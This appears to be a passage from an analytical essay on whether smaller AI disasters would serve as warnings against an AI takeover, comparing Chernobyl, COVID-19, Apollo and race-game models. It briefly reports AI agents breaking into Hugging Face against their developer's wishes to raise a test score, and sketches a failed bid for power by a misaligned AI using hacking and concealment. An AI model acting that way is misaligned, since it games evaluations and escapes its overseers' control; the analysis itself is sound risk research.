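On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test on a reactor at very low power. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. Two workers died within hours and 28 more people died of radiation sickness over the next few months. The authorities eventually moved about 350,000 people from their homes. A 2005 study by United Nations agencies and the three worst-affected countries projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Estimates that include small doses across the rest of Europe are several times higher.

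The first international report on Chernobyl mainly blamed the operators, who had broken several rules. In 1992 the advisory group that wrote it gave much more weight to the design of the reactor, a Soviet type called the RBMK. Steam bubbles in its cooling water increased the power, which produced more steam. The control rods had graphite sections that could briefly raise the power as the rods went in, so pressing the shutdown button could make things worse. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was.

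The technical reforms fitted this cause well. Over the next few years, engineers changed the fuel and control rods in the remaining RBMKs, added material that absorbs neutrons and made emergency shutdown faster. Some of the international reforms addressed Soviet secrecy. The Soviet Union had told the public abroad nothing about the accident until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days after it happened. By September 1986, countries had agreed a treaty that requires governments to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. In 1989, plant operators founded a worldwide association to inspect one another's stations, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996.

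Much stayed the same. The convention relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, and a poor report carries no penalty. Chernobyl's last working reactor ran until December 2000. Forty years after the accident, Russia was still operating several RBMKs, which lack the strong containment buildings that surround most Western reactors.

The public drew a broader lesson. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its nuclear plants, none of which was an RBMK. Some writers on AI risk think such reactions misplace the blame, because people came to distrust nuclear power in general when the fault lay with one design and the government that mishandled it. They are largely right. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so the reaction probably led to more deaths wherever coal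 replaced reactors. But the broader lesson had some basis, since three reactors of an American design melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 after a tsunami cut off their power.

A reaction this broad might do more to prevent an AI takeover than fixing the specific fault would. After a serious accident with a medical chatbot, fixing the fault would improve medical chatbots, while general distrust of AI might slow the whole industry. That distrust would also affect many harmless uses of AI, and it might miss the most dangerous ones, because voters can see a chatbot in a hospital more easily than an unreleased model inside a company.

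### COVID-19

Estimates put excess deaths from COVID-19 at about 15 million through the end of 2021, and at as many as 35 million when later years are included. A laboratory accident is one possible cause of the pandemic.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the possibility that a laboratory caused the pandemic should have been enough to justify a ban on the riskiest gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly. A simple calculation supports them. If there is only a 5% chance that a laboratory was responsible, the expected toll is 5% of 15 million, or 750,000 deaths, which is more than any industrial accident has caused. In August 2025 they wrote that such research was continuing "largely unfettered" around the world, and that political quarrels might have made the problem harder to fix. Some virologists reply that the research helps them recognise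 dangerous strains and prepare vaccines, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider its benefits negligible.

The United States did change its rules, however. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a stricter policy on research that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a replacement for Biden's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop paying for such work, but say there was little or no global coordination. A funding rule also doesn't apply to private laboratories that take no federal money.

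Governments did more to prepare for the next pandemic than the claim that nothing changed would suggest:

- China banned the eating of most wild land animals in February 2020.
- The European Union set up an agency for health emergencies in September 2021.
- The World Bank began hosting a Pandemic Fund for poorer countries in September 2022.
- Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022.
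- The World Health Organization's members strengthened its rules on health emergencies in June 2024. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left the hardest part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later talks.

The United States, the country with the most money to spend on preparedness, undid some of these gains within six years of the outbreak. In 2025 the Trump administration left the White House office largely unstaffed and cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had reached the public fastest. The United States also rejected the new rules on health emergencies and left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

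### When a disaster changes policy

Political scientists call a disaster that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of possible greater harm. It also affects a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get.

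The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and did highly visible damage. Congress, which had failed for 14 years to agree on an oil spill law, passed one within 17 months. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because the damage was harder to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

Attention alone is not enough to change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, including Birkland, 2021) gives the example of school shootings in the United States, which get a great deal of attention but seldom lead to reform because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. In Kingdon's theory, reform becomes possible when a problem, a ready-made policy and favourable politics come together. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States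 responded by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They think an AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government had prepared for it.

COVID-19 fits Birkland's definition poorly because it spread worldwide over months and officials knew about it before the public did. It still dominated politics. DeLeo and colleagues studied 25 years of disease outbreaks and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in COVID-19 cases went with almost 70% more mentions of new diseases in the Congressional Record and over 300% more stories in the New York Times. Congress passed 11 laws in response between March and August 2020, all meant to relieve the harm rather than prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not proof of learning, since many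 laws just send more money to existing programmes.

People also tend to learn over several disasters, often changing little until they have seen the same failure a few times. This is some comfort if AI incidents come in a series. But learning about one danger can leave people less ready for another. In *Is Federalism the Reason for Policy Failure in Hurricane Katrina?* (2008), Birkland and a co-author found that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had weakened the American government's ability to deal with natural disasters, as Katrina revealed in 2005.

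An AI-assisted pandemic would probably not fit Birkland's definition, for the same reasons that COVID-19 didn't. An AI attack that cut off a city's water would fit it much better, provided people learned quickly that AI was responsible.

### Comparisons across many disasters

Anyone can pick examples of people learning from disasters or failing to, so studies of many disasters are better evidence. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared 85 countries. They measured the number of floods, storms and other natural disasters in each country from 2007 to 2011, and the deaths and losses, against the country's long-term averages. They then looked at whether the country's policies for reducing such risks had improved by 2011–2015.

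About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters did no better than the rest and, if anything, slightly worse. Chile and Japan are both rich and both had unusually deadly disasters, but Chile reported far more progress than Japan. The study's main weakness is that governments scored their own policies from 1 to 5, and a government may give itself a lower score after a disaster has exposed its failings. Some reforms may also have taken longer than the study allowed.

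Studies that measure harm are more encouraging. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) examined 45 pairs of floods or droughts that struck the same area, on average 16 years apart. In 80% of the pairs, people were less vulnerable the second time. After a flood killed 79 people in Jakarta in 2007, the city mapped its flood risks and improved its emergency response. A somewhat smaller flood in 2013 killed 38. *Adapting to Flood Risk* (Gandhi, Kahn and colleagues, 2022) also found that floods did less damage in cities that had experienced more of them.

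The two sets of results are compatible, because a city can raise its levees and warn its residents sooner without any change in national policy. But Kreibich and colleagues found that when the second event was much more severe than the first, it almost always did more harm, even where people had learned from the first one. People had built levees and reservoirs for floods and droughts of the size they knew. A more severe second event did less harm in only two pairs of events, after heavy investment and better management.

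### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A second flood in Jakarta is the same kind of event as the first, but an AI-assisted pandemic and a takeover by a misaligned AI would have different causes. The oxygen fires of Apollo 1 and Apollo 13 had much more in common than the pandemic and the takeover would, yet NASA looked for the second hazard and still missed it. The July break-in is closer to a takeover than the pandemic is, because the agents acted against their developer's wishes, but they were trying to get a test score rather than power.

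AI also changes faster than spacecraft or reactors did. An RBMK reactor could run for decades, so engineers had time to improve it. By the time AI developers understand why one model misbehaved, they may have replaced it with another that has different faults. Reforms that need many governments to agree take even longer.

| Reform | Time from the disaster |
|---|---|
| Treaty on reporting nuclear accidents agreed | 5 months |
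| US oil spill law passed | 17 months |
| Redesigned Apollo spacecraft flown with a crew | More than 20 months |
| Pandemic Agreement adopted | More than 5 years |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety in force | More than 10 years |

If AI gained all the abilities a takeover would need two years after the first serious AI disaster, reforms as fast as the first three would come in time, but reforms as slow as the last two would not. The fast reforms were comparatively simple, had been argued over in Congress for years, or could be carried out by a single agency. OpenAI's new monitoring after the break-in was also the work of one organisation, and it took weeks.

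Competition does not fully distinguish AI companies from NASA, which was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon in 1967 and still kept its astronauts on the ground for more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. But no other American organisation could have flown to the Moon in NASA's place. The Soviet Union also stopped flying cosmonauts for 18 months after Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1 in April 1967, so neither side gained much of a lead from the other's accident. An American AI company that pauses has several rivals at home and more in China, and they are unlikely to all have accidents at about the same time.

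## How a smaller disaster can make a larger one more likely

People at least learned more about spacecraft from the Apollo 1 fire and about reactors from the Chernobyl accident. They might learn little from an early AI disaster, which could also leave them less able to prevent a takeover.

Toby Ord calls something with this kind of indirect effect an existential risk factor. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates his definition as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push the countries involved to use weapons of mass destruction or develop worse ones. Ord estimates that great-power war effectively adds more than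 one percentage point to existential risk over the next century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He puts the total risk at about one in six.

The effect of a smaller AI disaster on the risk of takeover is

P(disaster) × [P(takeover if it happens) − P(takeover if it doesn't)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster is 30% and the chance of a takeover without one is 10%. If a disaster raised the chance of takeover to 14%, the possibility of a disaster would add 1.2 percentage points to the overall risk of takeover. If it served as a warning and cut the chance to 6%, it would subtract the same amount. The calculation should count only changes that the disaster causes. Ord makes this distinction about climate change. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas evidence that the climate is less sensitive than people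 feared showed that the risk had been lower all along. Similarly, a disaster might reveal that AI was already more dangerous than people thought without making it more dangerous.

### Overloaded governments

A pandemic or a long blackout would occupy the ministers and officials who might otherwise regulate AI. Meanwhile, AI development could continue, because many researchers can work from home and data centres need few staff. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, while much of the world was in lockdown.

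But the same disaster could interrupt AI companies' supply of chips, electricity and money. A chip factory in Taiwan that lost its workers or power would stop supplying data centres around the world, and frightened investors might stop funding new data centres. A pandemic would probably slow governments more than AI companies, as long as essential workers kept working, but a long failure of the power grid could stop companies from training new models altogether.

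Slower AI development reduces the risk only if work on safeguards doesn't slow down even more. Suppose AI is five years from gaining all the abilities a takeover would need, and people need four years to prepare. If a disaster delayed AI by one year and the preparations by three, people would be ready a year after AI gained those abilities instead of a year before.

Disasters can also make governments more capable. Ord (2024) points out in *The Precipice revisited* that COVID-19 exposed weak global institutions but spurred the development of vaccines. After an AI-assisted pandemic, though, governments would probably improve their defences against disease first, and might not act on AI for years.

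### Why a disaster might not slow a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a disaster would make competitors more cautious only if it changed what they stood to gain or lose by going first. The paper models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do all the mental work that people can. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower.

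Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the chance that the AGI is safe, and *I* the leader's cost of deploying it. The follower gets a share *S* of the benefits. If the AGI is unsafe, each player suffers a loss *D*, regardless of who deployed it. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. As long as the follower's share is less than half, leading is better than following if

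*V* > *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

The size of the catastrophe has dropped out. It matters only when a player asks whether deployment is worth the expected cost at all, which requires

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)*π*].

If *V* lies between these two thresholds, a player deploys an AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if the other player deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

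Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a safe AGI is worth 8 to the leader and nothing to the follower, that deploying it costs the leader 1, and that each player loses 10 if the outcome is ruin. If the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, the leader expects to lose 2 and the follower 5, so each player wants to lead. Now suppose a disaster convinces both that they would lose 20 from ruin. The leader then expects to lose 7 and the follower 10, so leading is still better by 3.

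A disaster could even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Each would then believe that letting the rival go first raises the chance of ruin, and would have more reason to race if the disaster made ruin look worse. The last row of the table assumes that each player gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's a 45% chance.

| | Ruin costs 10 | Ruin costs 20 |
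|---|---|---|
| AGI is worth its expected cost above | 12 | 22 |
| Players race to deploy above, if they trust both AGIs equally | 2 | 2 |
| Players race to deploy above, if each trusts its own AGI more | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of zero means a player would deploy an AGI with no economic value, just to stop its rival from deploying first.

### What the race model assumes

Tan's result depends mostly on the model's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys with the same chance of ruin. Waiting therefore gives up the prize without making a catastrophe less likely. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war deters it from striking first.

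This result also depends on the winner taking nearly all the benefits. If the follower received 40% of them, the racing threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 10. A race in which the follower still has a large AI industry is therefore less reckless than one in the basic model.

Tan treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad ruin would be, but it could equally be evidence of how likely ruin is. If a disaster convinced both players that an AGI had only a 10% chance of being safe, the racing threshold would rise from 2 to 10. They would wait because they were less likely to get the prize, even though fear of ruin would still cancel out. This is an important gap in the argument, because a serious accident would probably lower people's confidence in the safety of the next system.

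In the model, a disaster can slow the race if governments respond by changing the payoffs. They could make developers post a large deposit, which developers would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. They could also agree to share the benefits. In the example where ruin is a loss of 10, a deposit of 20 or a 45% share for the follower would make the players as cautious as a planner who counted both their losses. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the loss from global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

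### When both sides could hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which both countries can choose caution. Each country develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at a faster, riskier one. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* from the added danger. Let *g* be what a country expects to gain from a better chance of coming first. If *g* is larger than *c*, both accelerate, even though both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger, mutual caution becomes stable. A disaster that raised both countries' estimates of *c* could therefore move them from a race to an agreement.

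It might not, because mutual acceleration remains stable too. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will pay the cost *c* whatever it does, so it may as well try to win. Let *r* be the probability it gives to the rival holding back. It follows from the payoffs of Abraham and colleagues that caution is better when

*rc* > *g*.

Suppose *g* is 20, *c* is 30 and each country is 70% confident that the other will hold back. Both choose caution, because 70% of 30 is 21, which is more than *g*. Then an AI-assisted attack raises their estimates of *c* to 40, but each blames the other, and its confidence that the other will hold back drops to 40%. Since 40% of 40 is only 16, both now race, even though they think racing is more dangerous than they did before the attack. These figures are invented, and others could easily give the opposite result, but the example shows that a disaster's effect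 on trust can outweigh its effect on fear.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see trust as the main obstacle, and argue that cooperation is in both sides' interest. An August 2026 blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely doom must be for a mutual pause to be stable. If winning is worth *W* and doom costs *D*, neither side gains by breaking the pause when the probability of doom is above

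*W* ÷ (*W* + *D*).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to remove the incentive to break a pause. The worse doom seems, the lower this threshold, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion. The results differ because breaking a pause creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, whereas deploying first in Tan's race only changes who creates it.

Tan's model is probably the better guide to the last weeks of a race between governments that can't check on each other. The models with a cautious option are probably better for the years before that. A disaster would be most useful if it came early and led to ways of verifying what the other side was doing. OpenAI's brief pauses in 2026 don't settle the argument, since a company can wait a few weeks without giving up the race. Abraham and colleagues also mention that small accidents could provoke a public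 backlash that stalls the country moving fastest and reduces its advantage, though their main model leaves this out.

### Responses that help the wrong side

People may also respond to a disaster by giving AI systems control over something a takeover would need, which makes a takeover easier. After an attack on its pumps, a water utility might let AI agents run them, because people could not react fast enough to the next attack. An army that had lost a battle to AI-controlled drones would want some of its own. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with saving soldiers' lives, and few voters would want to send people in their place.

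Protection against human attackers can also reduce takeover risk, because fast vaccines and repaired software would make a misaligned AI's weapons less effective. But some protections, such as giving an AI administrator access to the electricity grid, would give a misaligned AI new power. A government that had learned to fear only criminals with AI might see no reason to prefer protections that give AI no new power, such as a stockpile of masks.

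### Many small harms and one last shock

A disaster might help an AI take over. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how a series of disasters could also end in an existential catastrophe without a takeover.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the usual picture, in which a superintelligent AI causes one abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative alternative, many AI systems cause smaller harms that interact and gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

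She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. The already unstable markets crash. People riot, and years of growing distrust make it harder to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate.

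A smaller disaster can lead to an existential catastrophe without any AI having all the abilities a takeover would need. The weakest-link argument could therefore be entirely right about takeover and still not apply to this route. Because the larger catastrophe may come later, nobody can be sure a disaster is sub-existential until they have seen what follows it.

Whether smaller disasters leave a society more vulnerable to a larger one depends on how much it recovers between them. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, loses 15 in each disaster, and regains 10 before the next. After nine disasters and recoveries it has 55 units left, so a shock of 60 that it would have survived at the start now destroys it. If it regains all 15 each time, it never gets weaker. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether societies recover as fast as the harms arrive.

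History suggests that societies often survive large disasters. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without causing civilisation there to collapse. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, and she cites COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but it didn't cause a collapse, and trade and travel recovered within a few years. Connections also let unaffected regions send help, though not if every region fails at once, as in her scenario.

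The sociological objection is that people would fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kasirzadeh does allow for temporary recoveries and includes protests, but in her scenario the protests only add to the chaos. Organised resistance might instead win laws or compensation that made the next shock easier to absorb. But Jedlička also warns that the struggle between those who depend on AI and those it has displaced could itself become violent.

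Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that this complexity is realistic, and proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This seems worth doing even if her worst case is unlikely. But she has not yet simulated the process or shown where the point of no return would be. The last step in her argument, from a terrible global crisis to a permanent collapse, is also the hardest to believe. The milder version of her claim, that repeated AI disasters could leave the world less able to handle the next one, is much easier to accept because it doesn't need that step.

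### The victims of a warning

Some people who worry about takeover say they hope for a warning shot. There is nothing wrong with hoping for a near miss in which nobody gets hurt, but anyone hoping for a disaster is hoping for other people's deaths.

The argument for such a hope would be numerical. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people but reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million lives on average. Someone who cared only about the total number of deaths might conclude that they should let the attack happen.

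One reply is that nobody could know the second figure. A disaster might have no effect on takeover risk or even increase it, for the reasons above, while the 10,000 deaths would be certain. And if people learned that AI safety advocates had allowed an attack to make a point, they would have good reason never to trust the advocates' warnings again.

The objection would stand even if the figures were reliable. The people killed would not have agreed to die for a lesson, and their lives matter for their own sake. The US Public Health Service's syphilis study in Alabama would have been wrong however much doctors had learned from it. From 1932 to 1972, the Service withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis so that it could observe the course of the disease, even after penicillin had become the standard cure.

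People who are trying to prevent a disaster can still prepare to act if one happens. They can draft good laws now, to have them ready if a disaster makes reform possible. They can also press companies and armed forces to publish reports of their near misses, which provide some of the same evidence as a disaster without the deaths.

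## What the cases share and where they differ

Three of the five AI cases have already happened. The table's entries for the other two, the pandemic and the failed bid for power, are judgements about what would probably happen.

| | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hacking campaigns | False report about a ship | Pandemic made with AI's help | Failed bid for power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities used | Hacking, and teamwork over several days | Hacking | None of the six in the sample full set | Part of one, the weapon | Probably hacking and concealment, perhaps a weapon |
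| Abilities missing or never shown | Long-range planning, a weapon, physical industry | Most of the set, plus judgement about what it had found | All six, plus judgement about the cargo | Nearly all, including laboratory work | At least one, such as running industry |
| What filled the gap | OpenAI's computers, strangers' exposed credentials | People who chose targets and checked results | Secret data, an official format, armed forces | A person in a laboratory, then contagion | Nothing, so the attempt fails |
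| Harm so far | Stolen data and the cost of rebuilding | Stolen records | None known | None known | None |
| Plausible worst harm | A long outage at a hospital or other essential service | Weeks without power or water in many cities | War between nuclear powers | Millions of deaths | Millions of deaths |
| Attribution | Firm, from OpenAI's logs | Fairly firm, from AI companies and exposed conversations | Four anonymous sources | Difficult, perhaps impossible | Good if investigators seize a running copy |
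| Response | New monitoring, inquiries, a lawsuit, bills | Banned accounts, calls for better defence | Requests for inquiries | Probably vaccines and stricter filters | Probably strong, if people accept that no human was in charge |

In every case the AI lacks something a takeover would need, and in all but the last, people or circumstances make up for it. The hackers made up for it on purpose, while OpenAI and the American military did so by accident. The weakest-link argument is about when AI will gain the last ability it needs for a takeover, but the timing of these events depended at least as much on when people gave an AI access, equipment or trust.

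The AIs with more of the abilities were not always more dangerous. The chatbot that misidentified the cargo had none of the six abilities, yet its mistake could have led to a war, though the chance was small. The agents at Hugging Face were among the best hackers in the world, but they were mostly trying to get a high score on a test.

The public learned of AI's role in the three real cases because somebody chose to disclose it or was careless. OpenAI and Anthropic published what they had found, the hacker in Mexico left conversations open, and four people talked to CNN. Anyone responsible for a much worse disaster would have a stronger reason to keep quiet.

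Only the break-in and the failed bid for power involve an AI that acts against its developer's wishes, so they would teach people the most about takeover. The break-in did little harm, and the failed bid for power may never happen or may happen too late to help.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026, a group of researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI proposed eight conditions that a warning must meet to bring about effective action against superintelligence:

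- **Likely:** the event could plausibly happen, given what people know now.
- **Timely:** it happens while there is still time to prevent the larger catastrophe.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** it happens fast enough that people don't gradually get used to it.
- **Unexpected:** it is far enough outside what people thought plausible that they can't dismiss it as bad luck.
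- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it.
- **Backlash:** people turn against further AI development instead of wanting more of it.
- **Ready response:** well-placed advocates already have a workable policy.

Attribution here means that people believe AI was responsible, and the researchers say that belief need not be true. By this test, the outages of November 2026 could have served as a warning if enough people had blamed AI for them. Mistaken blame would be a poor basis for a law, since support might collapse once investigators found the real cause.

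The researchers graded pandemics, several military uses of AI and cyberattacks on essential services. They left out the last condition because it depends more on advocates than on the event. The other seven conditions apply to the five cases roughly as follows.

| Condition | Break-in | Hacking campaigns | Ship report | Pandemic | Failed bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Happened | Happened | Happened | Unclear | Unclear |
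| Timely | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Visceral | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Unexpected | Yes, to most people | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, to most people |
| Attributed to AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably not | Probably |
| Backlash | Some | Little | Little | Probably little | Probably |

A pandemic seems less clearly sudden and unexpected than the researchers assume. COVID-19 spread over months, and most people know that pandemics happen. Their doubts about attribution and backlash are more convincing. AI would probably help to develop the vaccine, and people would be grateful for it. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which AI companies respond to an AI-made bioweapon by asking for freedom to rush ahead with AI that defends against pandemics.

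They expect a cyberattack that cut off power or water to be visceral but not very surprising. They are more optimistic that people would attribute it to AI, because hackers now use AI so widely that the next such attack will almost certainly involve it. But people could know AI was involved and still mainly blame a foreign government, as happened after the attack on Minnesota's water systems.

The break-in meets most of the conditions but was not visceral. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. But LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people who knew about the talks said the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A researcher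 quitting because he fears for everyone's life may make a stronger impression than an account of stolen credentials.

The researchers' commitment to a halt probably affects their grades on backlash most. They count a warning as successful only if it leads people to restrain AI development, so they would consider a response that produced better vaccines and more secure software a failure. Someone who thinks good safeguards can make advanced AI safe would call OpenAI's new monitoring a success. The researchers also conclude that nobody should wait for a warning before acting, which they already believed. But not all their reasons depend on that belief. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely can still agree that a pandemic would be hard to trace to AI.

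*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* raises a different objection, which is that people infer that an event is a warning shot rather than observe it. The same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor bug to another. The backlash condition is open to this objection because it comes close to saying that a warning will work if people respond to it. The other conditions are more useful for prediction, since someone could judge before an event whether it would be sudden or easy to trace.

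### How likely a warning is to come in time

A smaller disaster can help people prevent a takeover only if it happens during the gap, after the disaster becomes possible and before a takeover does. Suppose a kind of disaster strikes at random at an average rate of *r* a year, and the gap lasts *T* years. The chance of at least one during the gap is

1 − *e*^(−*rT*),

where *e* is about 2.718. If *r* is 0.3, or roughly one disaster every three years, the chance is about 45% for a gap of two years and 14% for a gap of six months.

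People then have to learn from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 70% chance that they notice the disaster, a 60% chance that they then accept AI as a cause, and a 30% chance that they then act against the larger risk. For the two-year gap, the chance of a useful warning is

0.45 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%. For the six-month gap it is about 2%.

Nobody knows the value of any of these inputs. The rate is hard to estimate because nobody has firmly attributed a disaster above California's threshold to AI. Even at a rate of 0.3 disasters a year, the chance of two years without one would be 55%, so a quiet period of that length is weak evidence that the rate is low. The length of the gap depends on when AI gains the last ability a takeover would need, and people disagree about when that will be.

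The steps are not independent either. A disaster that everyone notices will probably get a better investigation and a stronger response. Suppose half of all disasters are loud, with chances of 90%, 90% and 50% at the three steps, and half are quiet, with chances of 50%, 30% and 10%. The averages are still 70%, 60% and 30%. But the loud disasters work as warnings about 40% of the time and the quiet ones less than 2% of the time, which raises the overall figure from 6% to about 9%. In this example, multiplying the averages understates the chance of a useful warning, and nearly all of that chance comes from the loud disasters.

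The basic calculation is also too optimistic because it counts a disaster on the last day of the gap as much as one on the first. The American oil spill law took 17 months. If a law on AI took as long, only a disaster in the first seven months of a two-year gap would come early enough. The chance of one in that time is 16%, and the chance of a useful warning falls to 2%. In a six-month gap, the law would always come too late.

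The rate would probably also rise as models improved. If it climbed steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 a year over the two years, the chance of at least one disaster would still be 45%, but two-thirds of the expected disasters would come in the second year. The formula doesn't suit a bid for power by an AI that can judge its chances, because such an AI would choose when to act.

Preparation could make a large difference. In the basic example, doubling the chance that people act, from 30% to 60%, doubles the chance of a useful warning to about 11%. Doubling the gap to four years raises it only to about 9%, although a longer gap would also leave more time for reform.

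### Forecasts of smaller and larger disasters

Few forecasters give separate figures for smaller AI disasters and existential ones. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives both in a six-step argument that misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier steps being true.

| Step | Probability of the step | Probability of reaching it |
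|---|---|---|
| AI that is powerful, plans ahead and understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
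| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the chance of trillion-dollar harm, the fourth step in his argument, at about 14%. He thought such harm would more likely than not stop short of full disempowerment, the fifth step, with an 8% chance of very costly harm without a takeover and a 5% chance of a takeover. On these figures, a world that suffers the smaller catastrophe has a 40% chance of also suffering the larger one, so the smaller one would be a very serious warning sign.

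The trillion dollars of damage might not be a clear warning, because it is the total from all such systems. Much of it could come from frauds that nobody connects, or in the last weeks before a takeover. Carlsmith's figures cover only AI that seeks power because of problems with its objectives, so they leave out human attackers and mistakes like the one about the ship. The total risk of smaller AI disasters must therefore be higher than his 8%. Carlsmith called his overall estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

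The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups thought catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction. This ratio doesn't apply directly to takeover, because an AI could take control and leave many people alive.

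Those forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, since the tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute found that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, while superforecasters had expected this in 2035 and experts in 2030.

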